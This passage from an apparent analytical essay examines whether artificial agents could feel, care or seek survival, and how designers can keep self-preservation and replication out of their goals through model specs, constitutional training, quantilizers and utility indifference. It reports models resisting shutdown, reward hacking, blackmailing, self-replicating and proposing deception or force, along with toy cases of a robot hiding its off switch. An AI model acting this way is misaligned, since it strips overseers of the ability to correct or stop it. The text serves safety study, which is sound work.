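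The substitute goal is also part of the robot, so it can change like any other part. Variants whose goals happen to be closer to reproduction will leave more copies, and van Hateren concludes that the goal will turn into reproduction "gradually, but inevitably". He expects this to happen faster in intelligent agents, which must be able to revise their sub-goals. Designers could try to isolate the goal from everything that learns, but he isn't sure they could keep it isolated. Isolation might also prevent agents from aligning their symbols with one another.

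This drift is inevitable only if agents copy themselves and pass on altered goals. People could avoid it by deciding which agents run next, as breeders decide which animals reproduce.

Meaning may also not depend on reproduction. In van Hateren's theory, an organism's estimate is about fitness because selection removed organisms whose estimates didn't track it. Training similarly removes versions of a network whose internal signals don't track what the task requires. By the same reasoning, a network trained to avoid stairs could have a signal that is about stairs. Van Hateren would reply that avoiding stairs is the designer's goal, and that only reproduction multiplies rare successes fast enough for his process of random change to work. This explains why the process needs reproduction, but it doesn't explain why a signal would need that process to have meaning.

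Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, argue that something has meaning for a system if it matters to the system's goals, given what the system can do and what its environment allows, and if the system recognises this. Those goals need not include staying alive. The paper's program begins with no notion of having goals. By observing its own behaviour, it learns what each action requires and changes, and which final state it seems to be aiming for. It can then explain an action by what the action contributed to that goal.

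Botelho and colleagues call this "cold" meaning, as opposed to meaning that is also felt. Their program can represent an event as important to itself without having to survive. This doesn't refute van Hateren, because their work is about what matters to a system, not how its symbols refer to things.

### Would such an agent feel anything?

Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, hope to build an agent that feels its needs. They think feelings evolved before other kinds of consciousness, which depend on them. Reflexes deal with familiar problems, but in a burning building an animal's normal breathing no longer restores its oxygen. Without feelings, animals caught there would act more and more randomly, and only those that happened to do the right thing would survive. An animal that feels itself suffocating can tell before it is too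 late whether its attempts to escape are working.

On this account, a feeling is good or bad for the animal that has it, differs in kind from other feelings, and competes with them for attention. Solms and colleagues argue that needs can't simply be added up. If an animal's overheating and suffocation both rate 8 out of 10, cooling down completely doesn't halve its problem, because it will still suffocate.

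The agent lives in a simple virtual world and must meet three different needs to stay "alive". It uses active inference, a method in which an agent keeps a model of its world, predicts the outcome of each plan, and favours plans that should keep it in its preferred states and reduce its uncertainty. It prioritises one need at a time, based on how urgent each need is and what opportunities it expects, and handles the others by routine. The simulator sends the agent a limited set of observations and receives only its actions, so the agent has no direct access even to its own simulated body. Because of this boundary, called a Markov blanket, the agent can be wrong about its own needs.

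Researchers sometimes use a place-preference test to look for feelings in animals. They might give a zebrafish cocaine in one part of its tank and see whether it keeps going back there. Cocaine doesn't feed the fish, so many scientists infer that the fish likes how the drug feels. Researchers who study animal and artificial consciousness chose this as the most compelling single test in an informal poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu.

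Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would pass a version of it, but they do not report running the test. Suppose a cleaning robot has learned that a green light on its dock means it is charging, and someone disconnects the power but leaves the light on. The robot would go to the dock, infer that its need for power was being met, and keep returning until its battery ran so low that the light could no longer mislead it.

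Even a successful test would not settle much, because Solms and colleagues accept that a faulty sensor could produce the same behaviour in an agent that felt nothing. They therefore rely on the mechanism rather than the behaviour, arguing that an agent may plausibly be said to feel something if it has to infer its own needs from a limited point of view and acts on its uncertainty about them. If so, the test requires no trickery, because gently pushing the agent away from its preferred state would already involve feeling.

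This argument uses "subjective" in two senses: belonging to the robot, and felt by it. The robot's estimate of its charge is subjective in the first sense, since it is the robot's own and may differ from the real charge. But a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high also gives an estimate that differs from reality. Solms and colleagues could reply that a scale has no needs and doesn't respond to its own uncertainty. That is true, but having needs and responding to uncertainty are also functions, and anyone who doubts that functions can produce experience will doubt that these can.

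According to Solms and colleagues, the neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that consciousness is tied to biology and that computation alone isn't enough. He allows that a physical robot with real energy needs and a structure to maintain could have a genuine, non-biological kind of homeostasis, but it would still lack autopoiesis, the process by which living things continually produce their own parts. Solms and colleagues treat his point about homeostasis as a concession, and add that autopoiesis can be engineered too.

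However, Seth's concession is about physical robots, and their agent is simulated. If a need reaches its limit, the agent "dies" only because a programmer wrote that rule. Man and colleagues made a similar complaint about earlier programs, which regulated numbers labelled "homeostatic" that had no effect on how well the programs worked. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, suggest ways for a simulation to address this, such as making an agent's senses less precise as its energy runs down. Low energy would then affect how well the agent works, but this wouldn't persuade anyone who thinks that feeling requires a living body.

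### Would it care about anyone else?

Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that agents which can be damaged and can die may come to care about others. Such an agent can't recover from its own death, so it has to stay away from death for as long as possible in a world it can't fully predict. One way to do this is to keep many options open. They measure an agent's options by its empowerment, meaning how much its actions can influence what happens next. Empowerment is usually defined as

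$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

Here *s* is the agent's present state, *A* is its action or series of actions, *S*′ is the resulting state, and *I* is the amount of information that *A* and *S*′ give about each other. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the available actions. If each action always leads to the same state, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach. A robot that can get to any of eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, and one that is permanently off has none.

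Other agents can add to these options or reduce them. If people open doors for the robot, it has a reason to make sure they can keep doing so. Christov-Moore and colleagues go further and argue that a vulnerable agent can't sharply separate itself from its surroundings, so it may come to treat others who reliably coordinate with it as part of itself.

The argument is weaker when people are rivals or are no longer needed. The table shows how many rooms a robot can reach depending on whether a particular person is free to act.

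| What the person does | Rooms if the person is free to act | Rooms if not | What the person adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens locked doors for the robot | 16 | 8 | 1 bit |
| Opens doors that now also open automatically | 16 | 16 | 0 bits |
| Keeps the robot out of half the rooms | 8 | 16 | –1 bit |

If the robot maximises its empowerment, it has a reason to protect someone who opens locked doors for it, but that reason disappears once the doors are automatic. It also has a reason to confine someone who keeps it out of rooms.

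Christov-Moore and colleagues accept that agents may restrict one another when one's gain is another's loss, but they think this often backfires in an open-ended world, where cooperation usually makes more futures possible for everyone. The robot might also keep a seemingly useless person around in case of an unforeseen problem. That gives it a reason to keep people available while doing so takes few resources, but not to respect what they want. Someone forced to open doors on command would add the same 1 bit. The paper's first example of a setting that needs caring agents is eldercare, where many people are too frail to do much for a robot.

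Christov-Moore and colleagues report no experiment of their own, but they cite one by Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. In its simplest version, two agents are each either full or hungry, and only one of them, the possessor, controls the food. At each step the possessor either eats, which leaves it full, or passes the food to its partner. A full agent that gets no food has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry. The possessor has a drive *D*, which is higher the further it is from its preferred state, and its reward is the amount by which this drive falls:

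$$r_{t+1}=\beta(D_t-D_{t+1})$$

The drive is about 0.05 when the agent is full and 3.00 when it is hungry. If the scaling constant β is 1, the agent receives a reward of −2.94 for becoming hungry and +2.94 for recovering.

A possessor with only its own drive hardly ever shared food, even when it could see whether its partner was hungry. Possessors began to share when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to the possessor's own. The rewards just one step ahead are enough to explain why. If the possessor is full and its partner is hungry, passing the food gains a reward of 1.47 from the partner's recovery and loses an average of 0.29 because the possessor may become hungry itself. If both are hungry, eating gains 2.94 and passing only 1.47, so the possessor feeds itself first.

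Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two larger worlds. In one, an accident could leave either agent unable to move until its partner fed it. Even there, the agents helped each other only when their drives were linked.

In the simplest version, the run also ended for both agents if either stayed hungry for ten steps, so a possessor that starved its partner shortened its own life. This made no difference to it because the reward included nothing for staying alive, and a full agent lost nothing when the run ended. An agent that valued every extra step would have had a reason to feed its partner, but only because the experimenters had made the run end when either agent starved.

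In these experiments, agents cared for their partners because the designers made the partner's need part of the agent's own, not because the agents could die. Designers can also choose how much the partner's need counts. A weight of one half would be too low for a robot that looks after people, because the robot would attend to its own needs first.

It isn't obvious that a caring robot needs a drive of its own, but having needs could help it understand people's needs. In another experiment by Yoshida and Man, agents learned to read a partner's outward expressions by learning how their own expressions matched their internal states. But the researchers had given both agents the same fixed link between state and expression. A robot and a patient share no such link, so a robot that knew only how its own hunger looked might learn very little from a hungry patient's face.

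Christov-Moore and colleagues also expect mortal agents to be cautious about anything they can't undo. For the agent, however, permanent shutdown is the hardest outcome to undo, and it leaves the agent with zero empowerment. They acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They suggest, without testing it, that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous.

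### Homeostasis without endless survival

Researchers could do much of this work without building an agent that tries to survive indefinitely. Yoshida and Man's reward, for example, has a built-in limit. Suppose a cleaning robot's target is a charge of 60 per cent, its drive is the square of its distance from the target, and β is again 1. The robot gains 400 by charging from 40 to 60 per cent, but loses 100 if it charges further to 70. It gains nothing overall by running the battery down and refilling it, because it loses as much reward while the charge falls as it gains while the charge rises.

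At 60 per cent charge, the robot can gain no more reward, so it loses nothing if its owner switches it off. At 40 per cent, it would lose the 400 in reward it was about to earn, so the owner would do better to let it charge first.

The experiment on digits didn't need endless survival either. Its network only compares two learning rates on its most recent images, although Man and colleagues describe the object in open-ended terms, as "simply to keep playing the game". Solms and colleagues' agent tries to stay within its preferred states rather than accumulate ever more of anything. Van Hateren's theory does need something open-ended, because it relies on successful lines being free to multiply. Christov-Moore and colleagues' agent begins with bounded needs but then seeks as many options as it can, without limit, over as long a time as it can.

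An agent can be homeostatic and still have unbounded goals. *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents* (Kelkar, 2021) distinguishes a narrow sense of homeostasis, in which a body returns to a fixed set point, from a broad sense that includes moving targets and learned preparation for future needs. During a fever, for example, the brain raises the temperature it maintains. Kelkar proposes agents that would learn new targets from the ones they start with, and he counts even career goals and social standing as things a person regulates. A robot that began by regulating its charge and then learned to seek an ever larger store of batteries could still be homeostatic in the broad sense. To keep such an agent's goals bounded, researchers would have to set limits and check that learning hadn't moved them.

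### Conditions for safe and humane study

Testing van Hateren's theory requires reproduction, but researchers can keep it inside a simulation. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, recommend studying how to control evolving systems while little is at stake, before such systems can produce very capable agents. One proposal is to let a population evolve for a while, copy the whole simulated world, and continue each copy with different random events. If similar agents evolve in every copy, researchers can partly predict what the process will produce, but if the copies diverge widely, one safe run is little evidence that the next will be safe.

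The simulation must also actually be isolated from real systems, unlike the tests in which Anthropic's models reached them. Physically disconnecting the computers is safer than telling the agents that they are offline. Researchers can also limit agents to a fixed set of actions within the simulation.

Agents may still adapt to flaws in a simulated world, as the Pong networks did. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training agents in one simulation and testing them in a more accurate one to get some idea of how they would behave in reality.

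Capping a population stops runaway growth but not selection. Avida's default grid has 60 by 60 cells, so it holds at most 3,600 organisms, according to *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*. An organism whose line doubled every generation would fill the grid in 12 generations, and the experiments run for about 10,000. In a full Avida grid, each new organism overwrites a neighbour, so the fastest copiers spread. In Schmidgall and Hays's row of cells, networks can't copy themselves into an occupied cell, so living longer matters more. Researchers who don't want to breed fast copiers should therefore block copying when the world is full. A cap need not spoil a test of van Hateren's theory, since limited resources eventually stop growth in nature too.

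People could also approve each copy before it runs. Human selection can work quickly. Ecoffet and colleagues cite breeders who produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but also the cane toads that people released in Australia, which caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were meant to solve. They note that human selection is too expensive for very large populations, and suggest that a model trained on human preferences might do some of the selecting. Agents might then evolve to satisfy the model instead of the people. Human approval also changes what the experiment measures, because a population selected by people is poor evidence of what survival alone would produce. To study the effects of survival alone, it would be better to let copying run automatically inside a closed and capped simulation, and to require human approval before any agent leaves it.

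These precautions protect people but not the agents. A full Avida grid that replaced all its organisms every generation would produce 36 million of them in 10,000 generations. There is little reason to think that Avida's organisms feel anything, but Solms and colleagues write that their own agent registers movement towards its end as "distressing feelings". If each such agent had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of suffering, an average of 36,000 would suffer in an experiment with 36 million.

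Their argument also allows for gentler experiments. If a small push away from a preferred state is enough to involve feeling, researchers can study feeling without starving an agent, and they can begin with one agent instead of millions. Solms and colleagues want scientists to agree in advance on what would count as evidence of feeling, so that critics can't change the standard after an agent meets it. That agreement could also commit researchers to pause when an agent meets the standard, and to continue only with the kind of ethical review that animal experiments require.

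Keeping people safe may not be good for the agents. Van Hateren compares controlling the reproduction and goals of artificial agents to keeping livestock. He thinks that doing this to agents capable of symbolic reasoning would presumably be unethical, and that they would resist. Anyone who agrees has a reason not to build such agents, because once they exist, people must either control beings that may have interests of their own or let them multiply.

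## How can designers keep survival and reproduction out of an agent's goals?

A cleaning robot may try to keep itself running even if nobody tells it to. It may lock the door so that nobody can switch it off before it finishes the floor. It may have inherited the tendency from earlier robots, if their owner copied whichever lasted longest. Or its language model may have learned from fiction to plead for its life. A measure that blocks one of these sources may not affect the others, so designers have to address each one.

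### Rules against self-preservation

Designers can easily leave survival out of an agent's instructions, and some developers of language models also prohibit it as a goal. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added a section called "No other objectives" in September 2025. The October 2025 version of this section limits models to goals that follow from their instructions (*Model Spec*, 2025). It rules out "model-enhancing aims such as self-preservation, evading shutdown, or accumulating compute", along with collecting data, credentials or other resources. Neither users nor the businesses that build products on the models can override it.

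The same edition sets limits on longer tasks. The model and the user first agree what the model may do, and the agreement must include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the model stops until someone confirms a new agreement. The model may not start other agents, modify itself or acquire resources unless its instructions explicitly allow it, and any agents it starts must obey the same limits and requests to stop. For example, if a cleaning robot's timer ran out at six o'clock, the robot and any second robot it had started would both stop then, even if the floor was still dirty.

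However, the section on objectives leaves a gap. It bans survival as a final goal but allows a model to consider self-preservation strictly as a means of following its instructions. Survival is also an instrumental goal for Omohundro's chess robot. A model that disabled a shutdown script to finish a user's maths problems could claim to be following its instructions, although the rules about timers and requests to stop weaken that claim.

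OpenAI revised the document again on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, presents the new edition as a response to models that take more consequential actions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares it with earlier wording. He welcomes a new section that requires models to actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report signs that this oversight has been compromised. This requirement narrows the gap, because a model can hardly support a shutdown while preventing it for the sake of a task. The new edition also forbids models to get round a prohibition by delegating, which would cover the chess robot that hires someone else to steal.

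However, users can now explicitly override the rule that models should limit their side effects, a change Mowshowitz regrets.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining its reasons. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down, not to seek power without authorisation, and not to copy itself out of its developers' control. Anthropic also encourages Claude to think afresh about memory and continuity instead of assuming that a human fear of death applies to it. Separately, the company has promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as it exists. This gives a model less reason to resist retirement if its goal is to preserve its weights, but not if its goal is to keep a process running or to keep pursuing its goals in the world.

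Clearer instructions can keep models from resisting shutdown. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, describes instructions that worked even when models learned they would be wiped and replaced. In Palisade's later tests, though, clear instructions didn't stop Grok 4 from resisting.

Writing a rule also doesn't ensure that a model will follow it in a situation the rule's writers didn't foresee. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had been assigned to hack, but only inside a test. By then, OpenAI's document had for months included instructions for models to stay within an agreed scope and to treat side effects as real even in what looks like a simulation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models don't yet fully reflect the new edition. In *Introducing Model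 Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) published a set of tests that measure how well models follow the document.

### Training against stated wishes

Developers have to train models to follow such rules. In an early attempt at Anthropic, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, trained models to reject expressions of a wish to survive or replicate. They began by observing that human ratings catch openly harmful answers but can miss subtler ones. They asked a model trained only to be helpful what it would do if other people might take away something essential to its survival. It proposed secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force.

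The researchers chose five traits: stated desires for power, for self-preservation and for self-replication; a tendency to take risks; and insistence on having an identity. They used constitutional AI, which replaces many human judgements with written principles.

1. A language model writes questions that should bring out a trait.
2. Another model writes two answers to each question.
3. A third model reads one of the principles and estimates which answer fits it better.
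4. The researchers use these comparisons to train a preference model, which gives any answer a score.
5. They train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, with the score as its reward.

Kundu and colleagues tested the preference model after the fourth step with multiple-choice questions on nine related traits, about 1,000 per trait. A typical question is whether the model would say that it should shape the political and economic world to serve its own goals. The preference model passes if it scores "no" above "yes". The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, did clearly better than preference models that Anthropic had trained for general helpfulness and harmlessness. A desire for survival was the easiest trait to detect. For most of the others, performance improved sharply only between 52 and 175 billion parameters.

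Training on answers from a model with 6.4 billion parameters gave better results than training on answers from models with 22 or 175 billion, possibly because the smallest model's answers were more varied.

The researchers then replaced the principles about particular traits with nine general ones, such as asking which answer someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. They generated 97,706 questions covering a wider range of traits. On some traits, the resulting preference model did almost as well as the one trained to detect them. It was weakest on insistence on identity, where it preferred the harmless answer nearly 60 per cent of the time; guessing would give 50 per cent. Human raters judged a chatbot trained with the general principles to be almost as harmless as one trained on a longer list of principles, and it expressed much less desire for power or survival.

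All of this concerns what models say. Kundu and colleagues don't claim that their models have desires. They care about what models say because a later system might use a model's written reasoning to choose actions. Many agents now work this way, which makes the method more useful than it was in 2023. But a model that never says it wants to survive may still disable a shutdown script, as models did in Palisade's 2025 experiments. Training on statements could also hide a problem, as Ofria's early tests did in Avida.

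Another possible drawback of the general principle, "Do what's best for humanity," is that it can never be completed. If a model adopted it as a goal, it would have a reason to stay on for as long as it believed it was doing good. Kundu and colleagues used the principle only as a standard for comparing answers, several of which put humanity's interests above the AI's own, but a model trained this way might also learn it as a goal. OpenAI's 2025 wording avoids this by telling its models to consider the company's aim of benefiting humanity when they interpret their rules, but never to act directly to benefit humanity unless explicitly instructed.

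### What models read about machines

A language model learns about AI from its training text before anyone teaches it how to behave. If that text mostly describes machines that rebel, the model may learn to act like them.

Researchers at Anthropic tested a related idea in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task, for example by changing the test that checks a program. They wrote two sets of training documents, neither of which demonstrated how to reward hack. One set described Claude as a model that often does it, and the other as a model that never does. The model trained on the first set became more likely to reward hack. Ordinary later training removed the most serious cases, such as overwriting the test, so developers can at least partly correct what a model learned earlier.

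In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying how much text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI the first stage of training included. They then asked the models what an AI would do in short scenarios. Extra text about misbehaviour made the models choose harmful actions more often, while extra text about good behaviour reduced harmful choices from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

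The researchers varied only the text about AI, so their result is stronger evidence for the effect of stories than the fall in blackmail after Anthropic trained Claude on both safety principles and fiction. But they tested small models choosing between described actions, which doesn't show that the same change would make a large agent shut itself down during a long task.

Filtering training text and adding to it have different weaknesses. A developer who removes every story about a rebellious robot still leaves in the stories about people who fight for their lives, and a model could apply those to itself. An agent that browses the web will also soon find the stories that were removed. Adding stories about machines that accept replacement at least gives the model another pattern to follow. However, those stories need to resemble the situations an agent will face, because a story about a polite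 household robot may teach the model little about what to do with an executive's private email.

Neither approach blocks the instrumental route to self-preservation, which doesn't depend on stories.

### Goals that can be finished

Designers can block that route by giving the agent less to gain from staying on. They might limit the cleaning robot's task in time and scope by having it clean one floor by six o'clock. Suppose the robot has four plans, and we know how often a human cleaner in its place would choose the equivalent of each.

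| Plan | Chance that the floor is clean by six | How often a person would choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean now | 95% | 60% |
| Recharge, then clean | 97% | 39.9% |
| Lock the owner out, then clean | 98% | 0.09% |
| Install a copy on a neighbour's robot as a backup, then clean | 99% | 0.01% |

A robot that maximises its chance of success copies itself onto the neighbour's robot, even though its task is small and ends at six today. The deadline doesn't prevent this, because it only removes the value of what happens after six. The robot also has no reason to delete the copy when it finishes, since the task has no requirements for the neighbour's robot.

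Bounded tasks do limit how much an agent can gain by going to extremes. Recharging already gives a 97 per cent chance of success, so no other plan can add more than 3 percentage points. If the designer subtracts 5 points for interfering with other people or their machines, the robot will recharge and clean. A harder job needs a larger penalty, because if the best ordinary plan had only a 40 per cent chance of success, an extreme one could add up to 60 points. For a robot whose goal is to clean as many floors as possible, forever, there may be no penalty large enough. The designer also has to define interference well enough that the robot can't cause the same damage without incurring the penalty.

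Another approach is satisficing, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. With a threshold of 90 per cent, cleaning now is good enough, but so are the other three plans, and the robot has no reason under this rule to avoid them. If it considers the backup copy first, it may accept that plan and stop looking. A satisficer is safe only if it considers ordinary plans first or has some other reason to prefer them.

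Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) gives such a reason. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that designers consider fairly safe, such as what people would do. It ranks these actions by how well they serve the goal, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random from that fraction, weighted by how common each action was. If *q* is 10 per cent, the robot keeps the two extreme plans, which together make up 0.1 per cent of human choices, and fills the remaining 9.9 per cent with recharging. It then recharges 99 per cent of the time, locks the owner out 0.9 per cent of the time, and makes the copy 0.1 per cent of the time.

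In general, for any action *a*,

$$P_q(a) \le \frac{P_{\text{base}}(a)}{q}$$

where *P*₍base₎ is the probability in the original distribution. A quantilizer with *q* at 10 per cent is therefore at most ten times as likely as the person to take any harmful action, and its expected harm is at most ten times as high. This holds even if the designers never thought of the harmful action, which is a large advantage over a list of prohibitions.

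Even so, a tenfold increase in a small risk adds up over repeated choices. If the robot makes this choice every day for 1,000 days, it has a 63 per cent chance of making at least one copy, compared with about 10 per cent for a person. A larger *q* is safer but less useful, and at 100 per cent the robot just imitates people. The method also needs a safe starting distribution. Nobody has one for tasks that people can't do, and a distribution learned from fiction might contain far more self-preservation than real cleaners show.

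Designers can also limit a goal with homeostatic set points, which are target levels for the agent to maintain. A robot with set points for battery charge and floor cleanliness can't make up for an empty battery by getting the floor extra clean. But a set point without a time limit can turn into a goal to keep running, so the designer also has to limit how long it applies and give no extra reward for being nearly certain of meeting it.

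Language models may not respect such limits even when they understand them. *BioBlue* (2025), by Pihlakas and colleagues, tested models in simple text simulations where they had to keep a quantity near a target, harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it, or balance several needs. The models often succeeded at first, but after a while some began to increase one quantity without limit and neglect the others, although the instructions hadn't changed. The paper argues that these failures looked like maximisation rather than simple incoherence. A designer who needs a limit to hold should therefore build it into the equipment as well, for example with a charger that cuts off at 80 per cent.

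When Rajamanoharan and Nanda asked models to shut down only after they had solved the last maths problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 trials, and o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 trials each. This is what one would expect if the models had resisted earlier shutdowns in order to finish their tasks.

### Systems that answer questions or provide a service

Designers could also avoid building one agent with broad goals. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of separate services, each with a limited task and limited resources. One service might design a better vacuum motor, another test it, and a third plan how to make it. Together they could improve technology, including AI itself, though none would have a reason to preserve the whole collection. If the owner replaced the testing service, for example, the design service would have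 no reason to interfere.

Bengio and colleagues go further with their proposed Scientist AI, which would explain and predict but not act. It has two main parts. One builds theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both keep track of uncertainty, so the system doesn't commit to one theory when several fit. If its data included robots pleading for their lives, it should treat the pleas as evidence about the people who wrote them, not as something to imitate.

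The Scientist AI could estimate how likely a robot is to lock its owner out without preferring either outcome. That would also make it useful as a check on agents. Before the robot carried out a plan, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and a separate rule would block the plan if the estimate was above, say, 1 per cent.

One objection is that people will turn such systems into agents. A user can ask which action would make the most money, have a short program carry out the answer, feed back the result, and ask again. This loop has the open-ended goal of making money, even though the predictor itself has no goal. The predictor's answers may then include protecting the loop from shutdown, because the loop makes no money once it stops.

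People have good reasons to build these loops. Someone who spends three minutes checking each of 1,000 steps will spend 50 hours on the task. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen adds that agents may learn better, because they can choose which experiments to run and which information to look for. People who use Drexler's services have a similar reason, since a customer who has to coordinate twenty of them will want a program to do it.

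The designs are still useful despite this objection. Drexler's separation makes each part easier to test and replace, and a company could give only the coordinator a long-term view. The Scientist AI can serve as a check even if everyone else keeps using agents. But the check has to predict the results of an agent's plans at least as well as the agent can, and it protects only the people whose agents have to pass it. Someone who wants an agent that reproduces can leave out the check.

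### Deciding which copies run

None of these designs prevents selection from favouring agents that last. To prevent that, people need to control which copies run and what those copies inherit.

A company that automatically copies its most successful agents' instructions every night could instead restore the same reviewed file each time, so that no edits carry over. If it still wants to copy from successful agents, an engineer can first read the one file to be copied, which is far less work than reading every agent's. The engineer should compare that file with both yesterday's version and one from months ago, because a series of edits that each look harmless can add up to an agent that guards its own funds.

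Review works only while agents can't copy themselves without it. For a model on a company's own servers, this means protecting the weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was limiting how quickly data could leave the systems that hold its models' weights. At one megabyte a second, a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days to transfer, which gives security staff time to notice. The text that users need is small enough to pass through easily.

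This does little to contain agents that consist mostly of text files, because 50 kilobytes of instructions would leave in a twentieth of a second at the same speed. The company that serves the underlying model can cut off such an agent by closing its account, but only if it recognises the agent and the agent can't open another account. These limits also don't help once a developer has published a model's weights, as Alibaba did with its Qwen models, because anyone with suitable hardware can then decide which copies run.

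### Rules on replication

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines for AI. The first is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability, so an agent couldn't get around it by making a slightly different successor.

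The words "be able to" make this red line very strict. Pan and colleagues treat it as crossed because of their results at Fudan, although they had told the models to replicate. If the red line is meant to stop AI systems from spreading without permission, a model that copies itself on request in a laboratory hasn't done any harm. But if it is meant to make such spreading impossible, waiting for an unrequested copy is too late. I think the stricter reading is better for deciding when a developer needs stronger security, and the looser one for deciding whether someone has broken a rule.

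Developers' safety frameworks use the first kind of test, in which models that reach a certain level of ability require more precautions. The original version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run and sustain additional copies of themselves. Later versions focus on models that could speed up AI research or reason well enough to undermine human control. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework also sets thresholds for self-improvement, but it lists replication among risks for further research and sets no thresholds for it.

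This makes some sense, because an AI that can do the work of AI researchers is probably dangerous whether or not it can copy itself. But an AI can have one ability without the other. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across four countries, although it is far from the most capable model available. A framework that applies only once an AI can do research could miss a weaker system that spreads well, as the Morris worm did with no intelligence.

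China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 also lists self-replication, along with acquiring outside resources and seeking power, among the ways that future AI might escape human control. Developers can't tell from this list when to stop. A more useful rule would specify who may authorise a copy, require a record of where each copy runs, and make someone responsible for switching it off. Developers could follow such a rule for models on their own servers, but for models that anyone can download, it would have to apply to the people who run them.

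## How can an agent be made to accept being switched off?

A rule that makes someone responsible for switching off an agent works only if the agent lets them. An agent can have a reason to resist even if survival isn't one of its goals, because a cleaning robot, for example, can't finish the floor once it is off. Deadlines and limits reduce what the robot stands to lose, but its owner may still need to stop it halfway through a job, perhaps because it has started using bleach on the carpet. If the robot's only goal is to remove dirt and the bleach is removing it, stopping would work against that goal.

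*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it lets its programmers alter it or switch it off, and preferably helps them do so. Such an agent doesn't manipulate or deceive them, and it repairs broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault. When it modifies itself or builds other agents, it preserves people's ability to correct it.

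Soares and colleagues would rather build an agent that has no reason to resist being switched off than penalise one for hiding its shutdown button or lying about what it is doing. They argue that a penalised agent would still have a reason to look for tricks that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

### Equal payoffs

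They study shutdown with a simple model in which the agent acts, people press a button or don't, and the agent acts again. They want a utility function that meets five criteria:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent this.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds helpers and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
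5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Suppose a clean floor is worth 10 to the robot, and there is a 50 per cent chance that its owner will press the button before the robot starts cleaning. The robot could hide the button, which lowers the chance to 10 per cent, or break a vase, which alarms the owner and raises it to 90 per cent. Either would take time, reducing the value of a clean floor to 9. The designer must also choose a payoff for shutting down after a press. The table shows the robot's expected utility, with its best option in bold.

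| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Hide the button | Break a vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

A payoff of 10 for being switched off works only while doing the floor is also worth 10. If the owner adds a second room and doubles the job's value, the robot again has a reason to hide the button.

Utility indifference avoids this by recalculating the payoff. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined someone guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator. An AI with a reason to avoid destruction would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard, so he looked for a way to make the AI indifferent. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's utility is

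$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if someone does}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}, a]$$

Here *a* is the agent's first action, *U_N* measures how well it does its normal work, and *U_S* measures how well it shuts down. After a press, the correction *f* adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press and subtracts the utility it expected from shutting down. Its expected utility is then the same either way, so it won't give up any cleaning to change the chance of a press. Soares and colleagues prove that until someone presses the button, the agent acts exactly like an ordinary agent that believes nobody will press it.

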